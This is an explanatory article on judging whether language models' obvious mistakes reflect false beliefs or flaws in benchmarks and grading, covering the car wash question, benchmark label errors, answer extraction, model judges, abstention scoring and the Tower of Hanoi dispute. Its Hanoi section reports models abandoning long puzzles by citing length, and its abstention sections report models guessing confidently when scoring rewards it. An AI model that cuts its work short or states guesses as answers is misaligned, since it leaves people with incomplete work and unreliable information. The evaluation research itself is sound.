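# Do a language model's obvious mistakes show false beliefs or faults in the scoring?

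## What an obvious mistake by a language model could show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models solve hard mathematical problems and write working software, but they sometimes fail questions that most adults find trivial. Evaluators then have to decide what the failure shows. An answer marked wrong may reflect a false belief, but it may also result from a badly worded question, an unlucky run or a faulty marking scheme.

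One such question spread across social media in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

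### The car wash results

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Wunderlich, reports a wider test by Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one gateway. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models with no other instructions, allowed only the answers "walk" and "drive", and asked for a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. For several models, the single run had been misleading. Perplexity's Sonar, which was right on the single run, was wrong all ten times, while GLM-4.7, which was wrong at first, was right six times out of ten.

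Opper ran this test itself and sells tools for "context engineering", which the article recommends at the end. Still, Wunderlich published the answers from every run, and an independent group found much the same thing by another method. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) gave to "walk" and "drive" after six phrasings of the question. Six of the models gave "walk" the higher probability on every phrasing. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability on all six, though it had answered correctly in only one run in ten in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different distances, wording and ways of reading off the answer, and any of these differences could have changed the result.

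Wunderlich also compared the models with people. Rapidata, a firm that collects quick judgements from phone users, put the question to 10,000 of them with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says this is better than 48 of the 53 models, but the number should be 46 according to the article's own table, in which seven models scored eight or more out of ten.

There are good reasons not to rely on the human figure. Rapidata places its tasks inside consumer apps, where people can answer a question instead of watching an advertisement. The firm tests newcomers on questions with known answers and keeps a running score for everyone, so the responses are probably not random clicks. But someone who wants to get back to a game has little reason to think carefully, and Wunderlich writes of people with "two buttons and no time to think". The article gives no breakdown by age, country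 or language. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), an earlier study of Rapidata's crowd, reports that participants came from all over the world and were younger than average. If the car wash crowd was similar, some of the wrong answers may be due to poor English. Trained volunteers who rated similar questions for Li and colleagues chose the right action 96.5% of the time. That figure instead overstates human accuracy, because a question entered the set only if at least four of five raters agreed on it.

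A further problem is that Wunderlich compared repeated runs of one model with single answers from many people. GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten and 71.5% of the people were right, so Wunderlich concluded that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human. But the human figure could come from 10,000 people who all waver, or from 7,150 who would always choose "drive" and 2,850 who would always choose "walk". To tell which, one would have to ask the same people again. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, did this with 49 participants, giving each a second look at every question they had got wrong and then asking for a justification.

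A right answer to the car wash question also shows less now than it did in February 2026, because models may have seen the question before. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky said that the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. That is too sweeping, since 37 of 50 models still chose "walk" in a later, undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*. But in another of Opper's runs, Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited the car wash test itself to support its correct answer.

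### From tokens to a score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the draws end in "drive" with probability 0.7, about three runs in ten will end in "walk" although nothing in the model has changed. A model that chose "drive" one time in ten would fail to choose it in about 35% of ten-run tests (0.9 to the tenth power), so some of Wunderlich's 33 "never" models may belong with the 15 that sometimes succeed. Many models also generate reasoning before the answer. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, attributes the car wash failures mainly to smaller models and to models with this "thinking" switched off.

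Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring. A grader, which may be a person, a short program or another language model, compares each response with an answer key. Wunderlich's test is in effect a benchmark with one question, and its key is the word "drive". On some runs Sonar Pro was marked correct after arguing that walking burns calories, food takes energy to produce, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less.

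A right answer can also mislead because a model can reach it for different reasons. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, a model may choose "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is its cautious default for any errand. Li and colleagues separate the two by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They built 100 pairs of everyday questions like this, with a hidden condition that applies in only one version. Claude Opus 4.6 made the choice that the condition required in nearly every trial where it applied, but also in 18% of the trials where it didn't.

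### Six verdicts

A wrong answer such as "walk" may be a *scoring artefact*, which is an error caused by the question, the answer key, the required format or the grading rather than by the model's reasoning. If only two words are permitted as answers, the model cannot ask where the car is. Grading can also introduce errors. When Li and colleagues told a grading model about the hidden condition, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong on the questions from which they had removed that condition.

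Or the model may have *misread the question* and given a sensible answer to a different one. One response in Opper's *10x run results* recommends walking to the car wash and driving the clean car home. That is good advice if the car is already at the car wash, and a listener might well assume it is, since someone whose car was at home would hardly need to ask.

A *slip* is a wrong answer to a question that the same model usually answers correctly under the same conditions. GPT-5's three failures in ten runs were slips. It gave the reason in a sentence when it answered correctly, but wrote about fuel efficiency in the three failures.

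Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose "drive". In one run it said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but it still chose "walk". This looks like *unused knowledge*, which a model shows when asked directly but does not apply in the task that needs it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models often recover such knowledge once the misleading framing is removed, at least where the model had noticed the trap and gone along with it. The prompt also affects accuracy. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with one structured prompt, but 0 to 30% of the time when that prompt was part of a longer one.

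A *failure of perception* occurs when a model misses or misreads part of its input, such as a detail in a picture or the letters of a word that reaches it as a single token. This is unlikely with a typed question about a car wash, but more plausible with a puzzle described in the IBM article. A video maker told several chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. They answered that he could not, though he only had to turn it over. ChatGPT gave the same answer when he showed it a photograph. It may have missed which way up the cup was, but it had already made the mistake from his description alone, so a failure of perception cannot fully explain it.

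That leaves an *error of belief*, in which the model consistently takes something false to be true and this shapes its other answers. In Opper's *1x run results*, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends walking because the user can then "easily transport your car to the wash". Taken literally, this means that a person can bring a car along on a walk. One sentence from one run is weak evidence that the model believes this. If it did, it should also tell people to walk when they need their car's tyres changed, and should say, when asked directly, that a car can come along on a walk.

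### Competence, performance and belief

Several of these verdicts rest on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows in behaviour on a given occasion. A student who knows the material but freezes in the exam has the competence but performs badly. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define both terms without the human notion of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers question whether a model's success shows competence but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

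A model can have a competence and still fail a test of it, for several reasons. The test may impose an *auxiliary demand*, something it requires besides the capacity under test. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which models did worse when they had to state which of two sentences was better English than when the experimenters compared the probabilities the models gave to each. A model may also be unable to do enough computation, as when it must answer at once without writing out intermediate steps. Or a second process inside the network may interfere with the one that would have solved the problem. Any of these might explain "walk", where the interfering process would be a habit of linking short distances with walking.

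The distinction is easy to abuse because "ideal conditions" is vague, so a defender of a model can blame any failure on the conditions. An experimenter can support that defence by naming the condition, changing it and getting the right answer. Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never chose "drive", but says a few paragraphs later that models do not fail for lack of capability. Ten failures under a single wording cannot show which claim is true.

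It is harder to say whether a mistake shows a false belief, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. On one account, a belief is a pattern of dispositions. Believing that the car must be at the car wash, for example, means being ready to answer, plan and advise accordingly in many situations. Others hold that a belief is an internal representation, something in the brain or the network that carries the content and guides behaviour. According to interpretationism, a subject has a belief if the best interpretation of everything it does, in its circumstances, ascribes that belief to it.

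The account of belief affects what an evaluator should look for. If beliefs are dispositions, the evaluator should ask the model further questions. If they are representations, the evaluator should look inside the model, but with caution. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model does from what information its internal activity encodes, and both from whether the model uses that information. An interpretationist would read Haiku's sentence alongside the rest of its output. If the same model gave sound advice about garages and car parks, the interpretationist would look for a less absurd reading of the sentence before ascribing the bizarre belief.

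### Why the verdict matters, and where to start

The six verdicts predict different things about the next question, and they call for different repairs.

| Verdict | What to expect next | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | The error disappears under a fair format or a careful regrading | Correct the test and leave the model alone |
| Misread question | A right answer once the question states where the car is | Fuller wording, or training to state assumptions |
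| Slip | A right answer on most reruns | Several runs and a majority vote |
| Unused knowledge | A right answer to "Must the car be there?", then a wrong one on the next errand of the same kind | Prompts or training that make the model check what a task requires |
| Failure of perception | A right answer when the same content arrives in a form the model handles well | Better input, or a tool that reads it |
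| Error of belief | Wrong answers in every wording, and on whatever follows from the false belief | Supply the correct fact, or retrain |

The wrong repair can make a model less accurate. If a model is right on each run with probability 0.7, as GPT-5 seemed to be, a majority vote over five independent runs gives the correct answer about 84% of the time. If a model is right only one time in ten, the vote gives the correct answer less than 1% of the time, so voting would remove nearly all of the few correct answers it gave.

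An evaluator should therefore first check the question, the answer key and the grading, and then whether the model answered a different question. The next steps are to repeat the run, reword the question, test the separate steps of the problem and, if the task involved images or exact characters, check what the model perceived. The evaluator should then examine the model's written reasoning and internal activity, compare the error with mistakes people make, and finally judge whether it shows a false belief. This order reflects how much effort each check takes and what it can rule out. Rereading one question and one response takes minutes and can show that there was no error. Studying internal activity requires specialists and access to the model's weights, and that work is wasted if the grader misjudged the answer.

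## Checking the question, the answer key and the grading

The first check needs only the question, the answer key, the model's full response and someone who can solve the problem. That person should solve it before looking at the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The problem describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, mentions 28 cookies and 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The answer in the key is 2. Solving the problem first gives 14 and reveals the error, but someone who looks at the key first may accept it because 28 cookies in 14 bags makes two per bag.

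The evaluator then checks the question for a contradiction, a missing assumption or a second reasonable interpretation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a question about the energy of a magnetic lattice that didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use for the spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model could calculate correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the answer key. Some questions have no solution, such as certain river-crossing puzzles in a much-discussed test of reasoning models.

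The next step is to read the model's raw response, because the results file may contain only the part that a program extracted. The model may also have reached a length limit before answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts empty and truncated answers as errors. This is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but a missing answer isn't evidence that the model holds a false belief.

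Last, the evaluator regrades the response by hand and accepts any equivalent form of the right answer. In a case from Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key gave it as (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, yet the benchmark's grading program gave the response a score of zero.

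### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues checked fifteen older benchmarks in this way. Researchers had largely stopped using them because models scored around 95% and most people attributed the remaining errors to bad labels. The team gave each question to several of the leading models as of January 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

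The table gives their figures for fourteen of the fifteen. It omits the other one, a set of questions about images, because that set had no single original answer to compare with. The final column shows by what proportion cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Removed or relabelled | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | One-step arithmetic | 9 of 159 | 90% |
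| SingleEq | One-equation arithmetic | 9 of 109 | 93% |
| MultiArith | Multi-step arithmetic | 6 of 174 | 89% |
| SVAMP | School arithmetic | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| MMLU | High school mathematics | 2 of 270 | 5% |
| Logical Deduction | Logic | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Object Counting | Logic | 9 of 200 | 24% |
| Navigate | Logic | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| TabFact | Reading tables | 30 of 200 | 75% |
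| HotpotQA | Reading passages | 72 of 250 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading passages | 90 of 250 | 82% |
| DROP | Reading passages | 47 of 250 | 77% |
| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 5 of 200 | 10% |

The last column depends on the models as well as on the benchmark. Nine bad questions out of 159 account for 90% of the errors on SingleOp because the models almost never failed the sound ones. The models made many real mistakes on the MMLU questions, so the two bad questions there account for only a small share of the errors. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so the share of errors due to the benchmark rises. The logic sets have few faults because computer programs generated them. SQuAD2.0 has many because its makers wanted questions with no answer in the passage, and some workers wrote nonsense. One worker changed "is" to "isn't" to produce "What isn't the gender income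 inequality in Bahrain?"

These counts are lower bounds, because nobody inspected an ambiguous question if every model happened to read it the way the key required. The inspectors could also have overcounted, since they knew that a strong model had disagreed with the key and may have been readier to find fault with it. A comparison with MMLU-Redux, which 14 human experts had checked separately, is reassuring. It includes a hundred of the inspectors' mathematics questions, and the two sets of annotations agree on 99 of them. On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

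Having a model repair the questions is riskier. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models revised questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. An automatic detector found at least two flaws in 97% of the original questions and in 64 to 68% of the revised ones, but it also found new flaws in 56 to 68% of the revised questions.

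Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real mistakes. Almost every model still got at least one question wrong on almost every platinum benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. In one Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models usually named the first, and Gemini did so just after working out the order correctly. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models got over 85% of them wrong.

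### Physics questions that a 2026 model always failed

This check is still necessary with newer models. Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks on which low scores suggested that current models struggle with advanced physics. On four of the benchmarks, the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at a total of 250 questions. A physicist who knew the subfield reviewed each one. The physicists blamed the question or the answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. They also blamed the model in 7 of another 58 cases from the other two benchmarks.

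Those 12 cases are about 5% of the 250, but that rate should not be applied to other failures, because bad questions are concentrated among those that a strong model never gets right. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, but the original figure covers 202 questions and the corrected one covers only the 116 that the auditors kept.

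On another benchmark, CritPt, the reported score was 32.3%. The auditors could not obtain the official answers, so they derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% on the original wording of these 56, which suggests that most of the difference came from the grading.

The remaining errors were substantive. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points in all four attempts. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule applies only with a further assumption.

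### Programs that extract the answer

Many benchmarks ask the model to finish with a set phrase such as "Final answer:" and use a program to extract whatever follows it. The program may not find the phrase, or it may find the answer but fail to match it with the key, as when the model writes "2.00" and the key has "2$".

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured both failures for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They compared the program's verdicts with those of Nemotron-Super, a large language model whose verdicts had matched those of human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost or gained when the program graded them.

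| Model | Multiple choice | Finding answers in a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −21.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −30.8 | −11.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −20.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | −10.3 |

Llama-3 70B broke the required format in over 60% of its mathematics responses, which accounts for nearly all of its 30-point loss. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on passages but still lost 28.7 points, mostly because its answers were wordier than the answer key. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, but the program's scoring could still lower their rank. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models on multiple choice, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose six.

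A stricter answer format does not solve the problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, against 73.6% when the models could reason first. The instruction made the output tidier but also stopped the models from writing out their working. The researchers also tried picking whichever option the model gave the highest probability, which requires no extraction. This lowered average accuracy on MMLU from 62.0% to 39.9%. In the grammar experiments that Millière and Rathkopf cite, however, comparing probabilities made models look better. Neither method is reliably better, so an evaluator who suspects that the format is affecting scores should try both.

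### Models as judges

A language model can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording, and a capable one usually grades better than a matching program. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the program's verdicts agreed with their reference verdicts on 94.4% of GSM8K responses but only 67.0% of responses to CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. With Qwen-3 14B as judge, agreement was 99.0% on GSM8K and 80.9% on CoQA. The smallest Qwen-3 model's verdicts agreed with the reference on only 50.2% of MMLU responses, little better than random guessing.

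*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared graders' marks with labels from raters who did not know which model had written a reply or how the graders had marked it. On 240 randomly chosen replies, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the labels 97.1% of the time and a rule-based program matched them 83.8% of the time. Two of the study's main statistical tests gave different results when the program did the grading.

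Even a grader with 97% accuracy is too inaccurate for easy questions. Suppose a grader misjudges 2.5% of both correct and wrong answers, and a model answers 990 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The grader will reject about 25 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the recorded errors will be grading mistakes. If the model answers only 500 correctly, the same grader will reject about 12 correct answers and 488 wrong ones, and grading mistakes will make up 2.5% of the recorded errors. Obvious mistakes by strong models resemble the first case, so someone should reread each one.

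Judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, warns that judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics. An audit that rereads only the rejected answers would miss these errors, so the evaluator should also reread a sample of the accepted ones. A second human reader also helps. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases where annotators and Nemotron-Super disagreed, and attributed 19% to a human misreading and 17% to a misreading by the model. In a third of the cases, either mark was reasonable.

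### When a wrong answer is a guess

Even when the question is sound and the answer really is wrong, the model may have been guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, which are hard to interpret as beliefs about the birthday.

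Most benchmarks reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" scores zero, so any answer with a chance of being right scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. Wunderlich's car wash test didn't offer that option, so a model with no belief about the answer still had to choose "walk" or "drive".

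Changing only the instructions can greatly change how many errors a model makes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no instruction about guessing, the model was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to the rest. When told never to abstain, it was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. Its knowledge was the same in both runs, so most of the errors in the second were guesses it made because it was told to answer every question.

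Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and charging for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. Answering pays if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. A model that wants the best score should answer only when its confidence is above the stated threshold.

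Take a model that is 70% confident that a certain treaty dates from 1700. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, so answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average and the model should answer. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. Answering is now worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2. With that penalty, answering would be worth 0.1 points and the model should guess, although its confidence is below the threshold.)

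In principle, the evaluator can use this to sort guesses from assertions by asking the question again with a high threshold and checking whether the model still gives the wrong answer. But this works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chances.

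### Evaluations that score abstention

The 2026 results on whether models follow such rules are mostly discouraging. In the *Nature* paper, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a program would get by always replying "I don't know".

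Stating the penalty did change which methods looked worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the penalty, the same method improved the scores of all four models.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that the wording of the instructions affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. For models like these, an abstention may show only that the prompt offered the phrase, and an answer given at a high threshold may still be a guess.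 Training models to follow any stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which uses the same penalty rule in training, describes earlier failures that researchers attributed to noisy training or to the limited capacity of a single model.

Public rankings have begun to count wrong answers separately from missing ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its main score is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

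The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. In a spring 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. A model's hallucination rate can help an evaluator interpret a single mistake, because a wrong answer is more likely to be a guess if it comes from a model that rarely abstains. The older incentive is weaker but still exists. According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, by November 2026 the company's overall index gave accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%.

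### From the benchmark to the single error

An error recorded on a faulty benchmark may still be the model's own. About half of the recorded errors on GSM8K came from the benchmark, so the odds that a given failure is real are roughly even before anyone examines it. Even on HotpotQA, where the share was 91%, about one recorded error in eleven was the model's own. A model can also be wrong on a faulty item. The SVAMP key was wrong about the bags of cookies, but a model that answered 86 would have been wrong too.

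Another problem from Vendrow and colleagues shows how a model's written working can help settle whether an answer is a mistake. A school has 67 classrooms with 66 students in each, its buses have six seats, and the question is how many buses a trip needs. The key is 737, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 738. In its working, the model divided 4,422 by 6, got exactly 737, and then added a bus on the ground that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus. An extra bus could be defended as a way to seat a teacher, but that reason doesn't appear in the working.

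## A disputed case: Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles

The unsolvable river-crossing puzzles come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave puzzles of increasing size to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. Critics replied the same month that the test was at fault, and both sides turned out to be partly right.

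### The puzzles and the original results

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of N disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must move the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other N − 1 go back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, the sequence is 1, 3, 7, 15, and in general M(N) = 2^N − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

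In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but the solver must plan ahead because many legal crossings make no progress toward a solution.

Shojaee and colleagues also used two other puzzles, Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of coloured counters) and Blocks World (restacking blocks). They mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each alongside a counterpart without long reasoning, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A simulator played through the moves each model listed, and one illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong.

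On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both versions failed on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed with eight. On River Crossing it failed with only three pairs, making its first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the size where they began to fail, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

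### Crossings that nobody could make

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Apple's team had used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but six or more pairs cannot all cross safely in a boat that size. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

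Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from their revised paper. They explained that six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but they did not say outright that the old versions were impossible. They added that their models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle does have a solution.

That answer is fair, but the result does not extend to all reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each, and it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but these need no planning because the pairs never have to separate. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few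 sequences are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard a crossing puzzle is.

### Answers that are too long

Lawsen next objected to the length of the answers. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so listing every move takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. The Apple team had set a limit of 64,000 tokens. In the revised paper, they removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

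The limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that models failed well before they ran out of room, but argued that they cut their answers short anyway. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model had broken off "to avoid making this too long". The simulator would score such an answer the same as one with an illegal move. (An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had assumed that models write out the full list again at every step of their reasoning, which would have used up the limit at seven or eight disks. Commenters pointed out that they don't.)

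Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models went wrong early. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, or around move 50 according to another part of the same paper. An answer cut short for length would be a correct list with the end missing, so the length limit doesn't explain an illegal move at that point.

Later studies support each side on a different point. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, yet success fell to nearly zero by eight disks. They ran each test only once. But a model can stop long before it reaches a limit. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for this in six models on puzzles with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models read each response and judged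 whether the model had abandoned the puzzle on the grounds that it needed too many tokens. The table shows how the failures divided.

| Model | Abandoned, citing length | Attempted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

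The top two are the models that Shojaee and colleagues relied on most, so Lawsen was right that stopping early matters. But the percentages combine all puzzle sizes, and these two models abandoned nearly all of the largest puzzles, so the failures at eight disks could still be mostly wrong moves, as Shojaee and colleagues reported.

Whether output length is an auxiliary demand depends on what the test is for. Each extra disk roughly doubles the amount of writing, while the rule for choosing a move stays the same. If the test is meant to measure planning, the writing is an auxiliary demand, and it soon outweighs everything else the puzzle requires. Shojaee and colleagues, however, count carrying out a long series of steps as part of reasoning, so length is part of what they wanted to measure. An evaluator has to decide which of these to measure before choosing the size of the puzzle.

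### Small errors in long answers

All-or-nothing grading is severe on long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. Lawsen works this out for T = 10,000, which is roughly the length of a ten-disk answer. With p = 0.9999 the chance of a perfect answer is about 37%. With p = 0.999 it is about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000. The same formula gives these chances for other sizes, at ten tokens per move:

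| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect answer, p = 0.9999 | Perfect answer, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 96.9% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 35.9% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% | almost 0 |

Lawsen traces this argument to earlier researchers but does not fully endorse it, because it assumes that a model cannot notice a problem and adapt. The argument also fits Apple's results badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means 95% of the time, its chance of getting a single move right would be about 99.8%. It should then solve eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66% of the time, but it almost never did.

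Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits poorly. They tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, including Hanoi with ten disks. They told the models exactly how to find each move and labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. They attribute the collapse to small errors that build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Because these errors are related to one another, the model does well until their total crosses a threshold.

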